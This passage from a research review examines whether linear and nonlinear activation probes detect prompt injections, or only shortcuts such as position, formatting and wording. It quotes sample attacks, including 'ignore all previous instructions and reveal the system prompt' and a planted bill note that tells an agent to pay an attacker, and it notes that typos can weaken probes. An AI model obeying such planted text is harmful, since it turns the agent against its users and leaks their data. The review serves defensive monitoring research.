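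Perceived authority is a good candidate for what all successful injections share, because it concerns the source of an instruction and not its content. But the agent experiment used a single planted command, so it doesn't show that Userness also predicts whether a model will send money or change a format. The 1,000 attempts also reuse 212 templates, so they aren't 1,000 independent tests.

Userness alone would also make a poor alarm. Even in the highest band, 30% of attacks failed. A colleague's harmless email asking a question probably sounds like a user too.

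### A signal for the overwritten task

*Do Large Language Models Encode Instruction Overwrites?*, a 2026 workshop paper, makes the most direct claim that following an injected instruction has its own signal. It reports that linear probes can detect whether a model is carrying out the original task or the injected one, and that the signal generalizes across attack templates and injected tasks. Steering along a single direction made models stick to the original task more often.

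If a probe trained on one injected payload also detects another, how strongly this supports a single representation depends on how different the payloads are. Generalizing from leaking a file to sending money would be much stronger evidence than generalizing from one requested phrase to another. A probe could also distinguish the injected task from the user's task by content alone. A model about to write a poem presumably has different activations from one about to translate a contract, no matter who asked for the poem. To rule this out, the comparison needs cases in which the user requests the same poem.

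### Attention drawn to the planted text

Qin and colleagues, whose classifiers for presence and following gave such different results, used attention as their input. Each attention head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. At the end of the prompt, the researchers added up each head's weights on the application's instructions (S_ins) and on the outside data (S_data), then computed

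ρ = S_ins / (S_ins + S_data)

A head with an attention weight of 0.3 on the instructions and 0.1 on the data has a ρ of 0.75. If an injection shifts 0.2 from the instructions to the data, ρ falls to 0.25. Each classifier is a weighted sum of these ratios over all the heads in the model.

The presence classifier, trained on any one of six kinds of attack, had an AUROC of 1.000 on all the others. The attacks included commands to ignore the model's instructions, false claims that the task was finished, and fake administrator notices. But nearly all the templates call for a response consisting only of some given text, and every attack ends with the same words telling the model to output nothing else. A classifier could transfer by detecting this shared wording.

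The planted tasks hardly vary either. Every attack tells the model to print one of 98 fixed strings, such as "haha pwned!" or "winter is coming". The average AUROC of 0.953 for predicting which attacks succeed therefore covers only one kind of planted task. Qin and colleagues tested transfer only for detecting whether an injection is present.

The strength of the application's prompt could account for some of that 0.953. The researchers used six versions, from a bare task description to one with reminders and a warning about planted commands. When Qwen3-8B classified the sentiment of texts, 53% of attacks succeeded against one of the weaker versions and none against the two strongest. If the score pools all six versions, their counts imply that a classifier that identified only the version would predict success with an AUROC of about 0.85. The real classifier reached about 0.98 on this task,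 so it must detect more than the version.

The two classifiers rely on different heads. In Qwen3-8B, the one for presence uses about 10 and the one for following uses 100 to 300, and their weights are nearly perpendicular. Qin and colleagues take this as evidence that detecting an injection and following it are distinct processes. But the truth probes showed that perpendicular weights are weak evidence of separate representations. A single classifier, trained to separate successful attacks from both failed attacks and clean texts, did almost as well as the pair, with an AUROC of 0.949.

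### Successful and failed attacks, scored separately

Gupta and Tembey compared five detection methods on two recent open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts for each model, and had a language model judge which attacks succeeded. They had to adapt several of the methods to fit a common format:

- *PIShield.* Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIShield*, trained a logistic regression on the activation at the last token of a text. They used 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 with an inserted instruction. Their premise is that clean data rarely contains instructions, and that models trained to follow instructions represent the difference.
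- *Attention Tracker.* This method measures how much attention the last token pays to the user's instruction. It uses only heads that turn away from that instruction during simple "ignore the previous instructions" attacks. The less attention these heads pay to the instruction, the higher the score.
- *Role score.* This is based on the role probes of Ye and colleagues, but it measures how much the planted text resembles a system prompt, not a user's message.
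- *Exposure probe.* This is the linear probe of Dong and colleagues, trained to detect an injection in the latest tool result.
- *J-lens probe.* Anthropic's method for finding words that a model is inclined to say later provides the input, and the probe learns to separate clean prompts from injected ones. It also uses activations from the reply, so it can't stop an attack before the reply begins.

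None of the methods used labels for success in training. The table shows how well each one separated failed and successful attacks from the same harmless prompts, as AUROC:

| Method | Qwen, failed | Qwen, successful | Gemma, failed | Gemma, successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.898 | 0.637 | 0.980 | 0.821 |
| J-lens probe | 0.850 | 0.753 | 0.788 | 0.519 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.691 | 0.949 | 0.636 | 0.887 |
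| Role score | 0.631 | 0.822 | 0.757 | 0.802 |
| Exposure probe | 0.812 | 0.873 | 0.615 | 0.855 |

PIShield and the J-lens probe detected failed attacks better than successful ones in both models, while the other three did better on successful ones. Overall AUROC doesn't show this difference. On Qwen, it is almost the same for PIShield (0.793) and Attention Tracker (0.794), but an operator who relied on PIShield would miss far more successful attacks.

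We can only estimate from the table how well the methods tell successful attacks from failed ones. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, Attention Tracker would rank a successful attack on Qwen above a failed one about 87% of the time, compared with 60% for the exposure probe and 18% for PIShield. A high PIShield score would therefore predict fairly well that an attack had failed.

Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model can easily recognize and reject a blatant injection, while a subtle one is harder to recognize and more likely to work. Their examples fit this. In one failed attack, a set of meeting notes contained an instruction to ignore all previous instructions and reveal the system prompt. In a successful one, an "internal note" in a support ticket contained a request for the addresses of administrator pages instead of a normal summary.

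But the examples also differ in wording and in the planted task, so the methods may be responding to these differences rather than to whether the model obeyed. To get more successful attacks, the researchers took failed ones, added text that presents the planted instruction as authoritative, and kept the versions that worked. These make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma (234 of 569), so a method that responds to the added text would score successful attacks higher than failed ones. For Qwen the share is only 7%, too small to explain the large gap in Attention Tracker's scores.

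The format may also have put PIShield at a disadvantage. Zou and colleagues designed it to check outside data without the user's instruction, but every prompt in this comparison, harmless or not, included that instruction. In their own tests, PIShield flagged 0.5% of clean texts and missed 1.4% of injected ones on average. Attention Tracker flagged 33% and missed 55%, mostly because it flagged nearly every long clean document and missed many injections in short ones. Yet Attention Tracker detected injections perfectly in the tests that Qin and colleagues ran. Because results vary this much between tests, the comparison is better evidence about the two kinds of signal than about which detector to use.

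### Predicting how an attack will end

Dong and colleagues compared different labels using the same kind of probe and model (Qwen3-8B), which removes many of these differences. Probes for whether the latest tool result contained an injection had an AUROC of 0.959 to 0.976 on held-out data. Probes for whether the attack eventually succeeded reached 0.825 to 0.891.

Following an injection could be as unified inside the model as the presence of one and still get lower probe scores. A tool result either contains an injection or doesn't, but the outcome of an attack may depend on what the agent does several turns later. The agents' outputs were also partly random, so the same activation could lead to either outcome.

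This experiment comes closest to testing whether a probe for following injected instructions works across different kinds of planted task. The training data came from agents with messaging and office tools, and some of the held-out data came from agents that handled bank accounts and travel bookings. The planted tasks must have differed at least in part, since an agent without banking tools can't transfer money. An AUROC of at least 0.825 is encouraging.

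However, the negative examples may include turns with no injection. If so, a probe could score well above 0.5 by detecting injections, even if it couldn't tell which ones would succeed. In the training data, attacks also succeeded in 63% of runs with messaging tools but only 1% with office tools. A probe could learn to tell these two settings apart as an easy cue, though that wouldn't obviously help it with bank accounts.

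### Obedience, presence or perceived authority

Presence is the only one of the three that clearly transfers. The exposure probes that Dong and colleagues trained on eight models had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 on attacks, system prompts and tools that were all new. Similar probes worked nearly as well on two base models, so a model can represent an injection before any post-training on which instructions to obey.

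Even so, a probe trained to detect whether an injection is present may, in some models, rely on something closer to whether the injection is influencing the model. Dong and colleagues had each model choose between statements about its situation and their opposites, then checked which choices tracked the probe's score. "Prompt-injection risk is present" was not the best match for any model. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was a statement that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond. For Gemma-4-31B, it was a statement that there was a risk of injected instructions influencing the planned response. This may help explain why the exposure probe did so much better on successful attacks in a closely related Gemma model.

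Perceived authority is the most plausible common cause of successful attacks. It varies while the command stays the same, it predicts success, and the role score also favored successful attacks in both models Gupta and Tembey tested. But a model can presumably treat a planted command as the user's and still refuse it because it is harmful. It can also follow planted text for other reasons, such as the text looking like part of the job.

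A shared signal for obeying injected instructions remains unproven. The only evidence that such a signal transfers between planted tasks comes from the workshop paper and the held-out tools, and simpler cues could explain both results. Heo and colleagues found no transfer between types of ordinary instruction, which is a reason to doubt transfer between injected ones, although obeying the wrong source may be easier to detect than complying with a rule about keywords.

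### The missing test

A better test would label each run by whether the model followed the injection, train a probe on all but one kind of planted task, and measure its AUROC on the kind left out. The AUROC should compare followed injections only with resisted ones. The kinds of task should call for different actions, such as sending money, leaking a file, deleting an appointment and changing the format of a summary. Each kind should appear with the same templates, user requests and system prompts, so that the probe can't use these to predict the label.

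The probe also needs baselines. A probe trained on the held-out kind would show how well any linear probe could do on it. If a presence probe or Userness predicted equally well whether the model follows the injection, there would be no need to assume a separate signal for obedience. The test should also include runs in which the user asks for the same action, because a probe that flags every bank transfer hasn't detected that the model is following an injection.

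The position of the probe matters too. If the model samples its words at random, it can follow an injection in one run and resist it in the next, with the same activation at the end of the prompt. A probe at that position can at best predict how often the model will comply, so the label should be the fraction of several runs in which the model complied. A probe placed just before the tool call could use what the model has written since the prompt.

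With 100 followed and 100 resisted injections of the held-out kind, the AUROC of a probe that performs at chance would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. Collecting 100 followed injections would take roughly 400 attacks on Qwen3-8B, which followed 24% of the injections that Dong and colleagues planted. GLM-5.2, a much larger model, followed only 0.4%, so the same test on it would take about 25,000 attacks or much stronger ones.

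## Tests of whether injection probes rely on shortcuts

A probe can transfer from one kind of injection to another without detecting anything about injections. Suppose money cases and leaks again shift activations in perpendicular directions, and a third number measures how far into the conversation an email arrives. In both the training and test data, injections always arrive late and harmless emails early. Money cases are at (2, 0, 3), leaks at (0, 2, 3) and harmless emails at (0, 0, 0). A difference-of-means probe trained only on money cases and harmless emails has weights (2, 0, 3), so it scores money cases at 13, leaks at 9 and harmless emails at 0. With a threshold of 6.5, halfway between the scores for money cases and harmless emails, it catches every leak.

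This would be misleading evidence of a single representation, because a harmless email that arrives late, at (0, 0, 3), also scores 9, so the probe can't distinguish it from a leak. The direction that the two kinds share reflects only the point at which the researchers planted their text.

Length, layout and wording can also act as shortcuts. For example, shared wording may explain why Qin and colleagues' presence classifier transferred so well between attack types. Testing on held-out data doesn't expose a shortcut that the training and test data share. Testing on matched negatives does, because they have the same length, layout or wording as the attacks but contain no injection.

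### One bill in five versions

Kale and Vishwanath ran this kind of test on six open models in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. They collected about 23,000 agent runs per model in AgentDojo, a simulated environment with banking, office, Slack and travel applications.

They first trained standard probes with the method of Dong and colleagues. The positive examples are moments when the agent has just read an injection. The negative examples are moments from the same attacked runs before the injection arrived or after the agent had moved on from it, so they also differ from the positive examples in timing and in how much text the agent has just read.

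A classifier can use these differences to score well without seeing the model's activations. Kale and Vishwanath fitted a logistic regression to seven numbers: the step number, the counts of messages and tool results so far, whether the latest message was a tool result, and the lengths of the prompt, the latest tool result and all tool results combined. Its AUROC was 0.96–0.98 in familiar applications and 0.91–0.96 in new ones. With only the first four numbers, which describe position, the AUROC was 0.80–0.86. The standard probes scored 0.97–1.00, so a good score on this test is weak evidence that a probe detects injections.

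Kale and Vishwanath then compared texts that the agent could have read at the same moment. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file, and the agent has just opened the file. It contains one of the following:

- *Real attack.* A formatted block, signed with the user's name, tells the agent to first send a payment to an attacker's account and mention which music service the user subscribes to.
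- *Plain-text attack.* The same request appears without the block around it.
- *Clean twin.* The file is the ordinary bill, with a car rental charge and a request for payment.
- *Harmless look-alike.* The same signed block contains only a notice that a planning review has moved to Friday.
- *Harmless instruction.* A sentence asks a human reader to bring a laptop to a workshop.

A good probe should flag only the first two. The table gives medians over the six models at the default threshold of 0.5, except for the AUROC, which compares real attacks with their clean twins:

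| Applications and training | AUROC | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged | Plain-text attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, standard probe | 0.87 | 80% | 98% | 90% | 98% |
| Familiar, new classifier on standard data | 0.92 | 59% | 95% | 81% | 97% |
| Familiar, new classifier with matched negatives | 0.98 | 17% | 11% | 33% | 96% |
| New, standard probe | 0.90 | 70% | 94% | 82% | 95% |
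| New, new classifier on standard data | 0.91 | 39% | 81% | 58% | 89% |
| New, new classifier with matched negatives | 0.92 | 6% | 10% | 15% | 58% |

The standard probes detected something about the injections, since real attacks usually scored higher than their clean twins. But most of the twins also scored above the threshold. In the bill example, a probe might flag the twin because of its position, or because an ordinary bill also contains a request for a bank transfer.

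Part of the improvement on clean twins comes from the new classifier, a regularized logistic regression. The rest comes from the training data, to which Kale and Vishwanath added clean twins, look-alikes, and other moments from clean runs, along with plain-text attacks as extra positives.

### What each addition fixed

They also added these examples separately, keeping the classifier and layer fixed. These are the median shares of harmless cases flagged in familiar applications:

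| Training data | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard data | 57% | 96% | 85% |
| + clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| + as many clean moments from other positions | 45% | 94% | 80% |
| + look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| + plain-text attacks | 64% | 96% | 87% |
| + clean twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% | 26% |
| Everything | 17% | 11% | 33% |

Clean twins, which come from the same moments as the attacks, helped much more than clean moments from other positions. The twins mostly removed the position shortcut and the look-alikes mostly removed the formatting shortcut, but neither removed both. Adding plain-text attacks did not reduce false alarms.

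The formatting fix also carried over only partly to other formats. All the look-alikes in training used the same signed block. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices after "TODO:" or a fake system-message label, the probe trained with matched negatives flagged 49% of them, compared with 92% for the same classifier trained on standard data. A probe may therefore need training look-alikes in every format that attackers use, just as it may need examples of every subtype.

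### New applications and a filter that reads only words

To test the probes on new applications, the researchers trained them on two of the four applications and tested them on the other two. False alarms stayed low, but detection varied by model. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean twins, the standard probe caught 30% of attacks in Gemma-4-31B, and matched negatives raised that to 82%. In Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 the share fell from 59% to 54%, and in Qwen3.5-9B both probes were weak, at 23% and 31%.

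Detection also depended on how Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold. With the threshold set to flag 1% of normal tool results in the training applications, the probe with matched negatives caught a median 82% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the standard probe caught 80%. With the threshold set to flag 1% of normal results in the new application, the standard probe caught more, 87% against 74%. Kale and Vishwanath explain that such a strict threshold is higher than most clean twins' scores, so most of the shortcut's effect doesn't show.

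With the classifier held fixed, matched negatives raised the median AUROC against clean twins in new applications only from 0.91 to 0.92. False alarms in those applications also fell, but much of that drop probably came from lower scores on all inputs, since the share of plain-text attacks flagged fell too, from 89% to 58%.

With the same matched negatives, a text filter that counts words and word pairs in the latest tool result had an AUROC of 0.99 against clean twins in familiar applications, slightly above the probe's 0.98. The filter has no access to activations, so a probe can also pass the twin test using information that is plain from the words. AgentDojo reuses attacker accounts, so in familiar applications either detector may have learned to recognize a particular bank account number. The filter did worse on plain-text attacks, and with the threshold from the training applications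 it caught only 38% of successful attacks in new applications.

### A banner full of gibberish

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, had already found a similar problem in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads screenshots of web pages. Their probe separated pages with a malicious banner from clean pages with an AUROC of 0.998. When they replaced the malicious text with gibberish, keeping the banner's position, font and color, the probe still separated these pages from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. But it separated malicious banners from gibberish ones no better than chance (0.489). It did better at separating malicious banners from banners with harmless instructions (0.718) and from plain colored rectangles (0.990), so it seems to have responded mainly to text on a banner.

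With only 20 test runs, the 95% interval for the comparison with gibberish was 0.33 to 0.65, so the probe could still be moderately able to distinguish the attack from gibberish. The gibberish also kept some of the attack's typography. Li and colleagues ran the random-label check too, and their method passed with an AUROC of 0.492, but that check can't expose shortcuts.

### Holding out whole datasets

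In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested how well probes transfer between 18 datasets. The datasets contained 105,000 prompts, including injections in emails and tool results, openly harmful requests, attempts to extract a password, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Fomin left out one dataset at a time, trained probes on the other 17 and tested them on the one left out, whereas ordinary cross-validation trains and tests on different prompts from the same datasets.

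| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin attributes the gap to how researchers build these benchmarks. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so any feature that identifies one of these datasets also reveals the label. A linear classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the activations 89% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

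The evidence that such shortcuts cause the gap is incomplete, and Fomin doesn't claim that they do. In a related probe that used thousands of separate features, removing all the identified shortcuts changed the average AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, presumably because other features carried the same information. Deleting the 16 directions that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points, while deleting random directions had almost no effect. Directions that identify the source of a prompt therefore seem to overlap with those that help detect attacks. The effects ranged from a gain of 21 points on one dataset of injected emails to a loss of 34 on InjecAgent, where instructions are planted in tool results.

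Part of the drop in AUROC could also come from how Fomin combined the results. The main figures pool scores from separate probes, one for each left-out dataset. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled AUROC falls even when each ranks its own dataset well. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets, so the scores weren't on a common scale. On individual datasets with both classes, AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

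Differences between kinds of attack can't explain all the variation in accuracy. The InjecAgent and BIPIA datasets both contain indirect injections, but the probe on Llama-3.1-8B classified 98.9% of InjecAgent correctly and 63.1% of BIPIA. The probe on Qwen-3.5-2B had 0% accuracy on InjecAgent.

Fomin also left out all the datasets of one kind together. For indirect injections, accuracy fell only from 62.3% to 61.6%, so training on other injection datasets had barely helped the probe with a new one. This is hard to reconcile with a strong direction shared by all injections, unless features of the individual datasets kept the training from finding it. For openly harmful requests, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, so examples from one dataset did help with the other.

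### Bombs, bread and Python processes

In *False Sense of Security* (September 2025), Wang, Wei and colleagues reported even worse failures in probes for harmful requests. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but 0–43% accurate on two unfamiliar collections of harmful requests. One probe for Llama-3.1-70B fell from 99.4% to less than 1%. A simple classifier based on word counts did nearly as well as the probes on familiar datasets.

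An accuracy near zero means that the probe classified almost every unfamiliar harmful request as harmless. One possible reason is that its harmful training examples were mostly questions and its harmless ones mostly commands. A probe that had learned this difference would classify a command to build a weapon as harmless.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each request and keep its structure. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes had classified about 99% of the originals correctly, but they flagged 63–92% of the harmless versions as harmful. GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions to change their structure as well, and the probes classified 83–100% of the paraphrases correctly.

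Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes rely on the way instructions are phrased. The first result supports this well. The second is weaker evidence, because the same probes also classified most unfamiliar harmful requests as harmless. A probe that classifies anything unusual as harmless would also be right about harmless paraphrases. Testing the probes on paraphrases of the original harmful requests would distinguish the two explanations.

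Individual words also affected the probes, which gave false alarms on 40–80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

### A few typos

A probe can also be too sensitive to the position it reads from. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activation at the end of the user's message to flag injections, jailbreaks and other malicious messages. They then added ordinary slips, such as a wrong letter in the last word, a misplaced capital or a period in place of a question mark. Changing an average of 3.3 characters per message cut the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate from 97.4% to 85.4%, while AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993.

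A more flexible classifier at the same position lost 12.5 points, so the probe's linearity wasn't the problem. In three models, a typo rotated the activation at its own token by 43–56 degrees, but about ten tokens later the effect was less than 15% as large. Most of the typos were near the end of the message, where the probe reads.

David and colleagues therefore added a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the message, retrained the probe to read at the end of that text, and removed it before the model replied. The probe then caught 98.7% of attacks with typos, while a probe trained on messages with typos but no added text caught 93.8%. Probes that combined scores from the whole message lost at most half a point, except for one that gave every token equal weight, which lost 17 points when every second word had a typo.

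A language model judged that the models understood the request in the same way in 94.6% of cases with errors, and the information was still present a few tokens later. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the model has a single representation of malicious requests. Changing the dataset hurt the probes more than typos did. With whole datasets held out and no typos, AUROC fell to 0.81–0.92 for the five types of probe tested.

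### Are shortcuts just a fault of the data?

These results may only reflect bad training data, not how models represent injections. Even if a probe has learned to count messages, the model may also have a direction for every kind of injection. Training with better negative examples recovers much of the signal, at least in familiar applications. The models that Wang and colleagues studied also classified 96.5–100% of requests correctly when asked directly whether they were harmful, so they could make a distinction that the probes had missed.

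I think "fault of the data" is right as an account of why these probes failed.

Other injection defenses learn similar shortcuts. Kale and Vishwanath's text filter, when trained on standard data, flagged 81% of look-alikes. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that inserting a single word common in attacks raised refusals of harmless requests by 40–50% in models fine-tuned to resist injections.

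Dong and colleagues are more optimistic. As they enlarged the training set for their probe on Qwen3-8B, the gap between its AUROC on training data and on held-out data narrowed. They take this as a sign that the probe relied less on shortcuts. It also reached an AUROC of 0.965 on two other benchmarks. But these results can only rule out shortcuts specific to the training data. In AgentDojo, position and length distinguish injections in both the training and the held-out data, so a probe that used them would also show a small gap.

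Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, and none closed the gap. This doesn't refute the reply either, because if every prompt in some format is malicious, adding matched negatives can supply the missing harmless prompts but reweighting can't.

The recovered signal is still weak evidence for a single representation. It indicates whether an injection is present, not whether the model follows it. A word filter can match it in familiar applications, and the ranking hardly improved in new ones. Shortcuts therefore weaken the case for a single representation, but they are not evidence against one. Failed transfer would be better evidence of separate representations if the probes had been trained with matched negatives and a probe trained on the new kind of injection succeeded under the same controls.

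### Controls for a claim of a universal probe

Someone who claims that one probe detects every kind of injection, or every kind of deception, should report at least these tests:

1. *Baselines without the model.* The probe should beat one classifier that uses only lengths and positions and another that uses only words, on the same test.
2. *Matched negatives.* Each positive should outscore harmless text at the same moment and in the same format, including formats for which the training data had no look-alikes.
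3. *Positives without the usual signs.* The probe should still catch attacks in plain text and paraphrases of harmful requests.
4. *Harmless against harmless.* Two sets of harmless text should get similar scores. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe on an early layer separated two harmless collections with an AUROC of 0.866, but harmful from harmless prompts with only 0.643.
5. *Kinds and datasets left out separately.* Leaving out a kind while keeping its dataset's format in training tests for a shared representation. Leaving out a dataset while keeping its kinds tests for dependence on the source. A probe trained on the left-out data shows what was achievable.
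6. *Small edits.* Typos and changes of punctuation should have little effect, especially near the token that the probe reads.
7. *Results for each kind at a realistic threshold.* Researchers should set the threshold without test labels and report it on several sources of harmless text. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a threshold meant to block 1% of ordinary instructions blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in another collection.

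Showing that a probe detects when a model follows an injection also requires testing it on the resisted injections and user-requested actions described earlier. Deception probes need similar tests of whether they are detecting something that usually accompanies lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) includes such a test for compliance, on which all but one of the earlier probes it examined scored below chance.

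Kale and Vishwanath's probe does well against clean twins in familiar applications, but it doesn't clearly beat the word filter there. It also flags about half of the look-alikes in unfamiliar formats.

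## Probes with several directions or a curved boundary

Matched negatives can stop a linear probe from learning a shortcut, but the probe still has only one direction and one flat boundary. If leaks and payments move activations in opposite directions, no training data will let it detect both. Researchers have tried detectors that combine several directions or use a curved boundary. Other researchers keep the boundary flat and limit the directions the probe may use.

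The table gives the main designs, with the number of weights each must learn when an activation has 5,376 numbers, as in Gemma-3-27B:

| Design | Score | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | w·h + b | 5,377 |
| Mean or maximum of 16 linear probes | mean or largest of wₖ·h + bₖ | 86,032 |
| Gated mixture of 16 linear probes | Σ gₖ(h)(wₖ·h + bₖ) | 172,064 |
| Linear probe on 19 chosen directions | a·(Uᵀh) + b | 20 |
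| Quadratic probe with 64 squared terms | w·h + b + Σ λᵣ(uᵣ·h)² | 349,505 |
| Neural network with 256 hidden units | v·ReLU(Wh + c) + b | 1,376,769 |
| Attention probe | Σ αₜ(v·hₜ) | 10,752 |

### Combining linear probes

If we train a separate linear probe for each subtype and average their scores, the result is a linear probe whose weights are the averages of the separate weights. It therefore has all the limits of the summed probe. Averaging helps only by cancelling random errors in the weights. The linear ensemble in *Telling FIBS* also averages probes, from up to six layers, but they were all trained on the same labels, so it doesn't test whether separate probes for separate subtypes help.

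The maximum changes the shape of the boundary because it flags an activation if any probe does, which leaves a convex region unflagged. With enough probes, it can separate two finite sets of examples even when their convex hulls overlap, as long as no bad example lies inside the hull of the harmless ones. Each bad example can then have its own probe, with a flat boundary that separates it from all the harmless examples. The maximum can therefore handle subtypes that move activations in opposite directions. It can also handle the matching rule from the email example by flagging cases where the two numbers add up to more than 1 or less than −1.

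To build it, you need examples of every subtype, labeled by subtype, and probe scores on a common scale. One badly calibrated probe can produce all the false alarms you allow for the whole set. The threshold also has to rise with the number of probes, as in the earlier calculation.

A gated mixture can avoid the higher threshold. The gate gives each probe a weight

gₖ(h) = exp(vₖ·h + cₖ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ·h + cⱼ)

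These weights are positive and add up to 1. If the activation shows whether the agent is handling a payment or a file, the gate can use the relevant probe and ignore noise in the others. In the example with sixteen perpendicular subtypes, a perfect gate would catch 95% of bad cases at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 78% when using the highest score. But if the gate picked the wrong probe for one bad case in five, it would catch only 76%. It could also learn to recognize the training datasets, which would not help in a new application.

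Moustafa and colleagues suggest a gated mixture for deception but leave it to future work. No published study appears to compare a maximum or a gated mixture with one linear probe when both are trained on the same data and tested on subtypes missing from it. In the most similar experiments, Azizian and colleagues tested weighted sums of probes from six tasks on a seventh task, but a weighted sum is still linear. Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe for each dataset from the test results, which a gate in deployment couldn't do.

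Examples of some subtypes may be scarce. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on one to ten positive examples of spam or dishonest answers. Using every available negative (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty) instead of a balanced training set raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. This advantage almost disappeared with 50 to 150 positives.

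They also had GPT-4o-mini write more spam. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but increasing them ten or twenty times gave worse results. So a few real examples of a rare subtype may be worth using, especially since all the subtype probes can share the same negatives. But the study treated spam and dishonesty each as one category, so it doesn't show that a handful of examples can cover a mixed category.

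### Squares, products and small networks

A quadratic probe adds a weight for every product of two entries of the activation:

score = b + w·h + hᵀWh

With 5,376 entries, that makes about 14.5 million distinct weights. By Cover's count, such a probe could fit any labeling of that many examples if their products were in general position. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, use a much smaller version:

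score = b + w·h + Σ λᵣ(uᵣ·h)²

Each uᵣ is a direction, and λᵣ sets how much a large positive or negative value along that direction raises or lowers the score. One squared term is enough to catch two subtypes that move activations in opposite directions. Two squared terms are enough for the matching rule, because the product xy equals ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)². For the sixteen perpendicular subtypes, adding up the squared coordinates would catch about 46% of bad cases at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 9% for the plain sum.

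Oldfield and colleagues also use cubes and higher powers, up to the fifth, and call the result a truncated polynomial classifier. They train an ordinary linear probe, freeze it, and then add one power at a time. In use, the monitor can stop at the linear score when the answer is clear and compute higher powers only for uncertain cases.

A small neural network, often called an MLP, can draw still more complicated boundaries. In the table's formula, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose each hidden unit measures one subtype and stays at zero until its coordinate passes 2 noise units. Noise alone then leaves the unit at zero about 98% of the time, so the network can add up many units without adding up most of their noise. With enough units, it can also flag bad examples surrounded by harmless ones, which the maximum can't do. But it has many more weights to fit, and it's harder to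 tell which combinations of entries caused an alarm.

An attention probe repairs a different failure, in which a few important tokens get lost among hundreds of others. In the form that Tyagi and Heimersheim tested, it gives token t the weight

αₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·hₛ)

and takes the weighted average of the token scores v·hₜ. In the earlier email, 20 of 400 tokens scored 1 and the rest 0, so the mean was 0.05. If q·hₜ is 5 higher for those 20 tokens, they get 89% of the attention and the email scores 0.89. This costs only one more vector of weights than a linear probe without a constant, although that vector also has to be learned from the training examples and can pick up a shortcut such as a signature. For a single token the attention weight is always 1, so the probe is linear and can't handle opposite shifts there.

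### What curvature gains on harmful requests

Oldfield and colleagues trained their probes on WildGuardMix, a collection of about 87,000 prompts labeled harmful or harmless. They report F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts flagged with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. These are the scores out of 100 on test prompts:

| Model | Linear | Neural network | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
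| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe scored at most 1.35 points higher than the linear probe. All three kinds of probe scored 9 to 13 points lower on the separate test prompts than on the validation prompts, which came from the same collection as the training prompts. The change of data therefore affected scores far more than the shape of the boundary did.

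Averages can hide large differences between subtypes. On Gemma, the polynomial probe was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on prompts about private individuals and social stereotypes. This is consistent with a single direction working poorly for these subtypes. But these were the largest gains among many categories, and the study didn't leave any category out of training.

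The polynomial probe also did better on some unfamiliar datasets. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, it flagged 82.2% of harmful prompts and 8.0% of harmless ones, compared with 78.7% and 12.5% for the linear probe. Because both rates improved, a different threshold can't explain the result. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, it flagged 90.0% of harmful texts, compared with 85.4% for the linear probe, but both probes flagged about a third of the harmless ones.

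Some of those errors occur because datasets differ on what counts as harmful. For example, the probe flags a request for bikini wallpapers that is labeled harmless in ToxicChat. Training on WildGuardMix cannot teach a probe another dataset's labeling policy. These tests also covered only one layer of one model, and the large training set favored flexible probes. Oldfield and colleagues expect small datasets to require stronger measures against overfitting.

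### Curvature and unfamiliar lies

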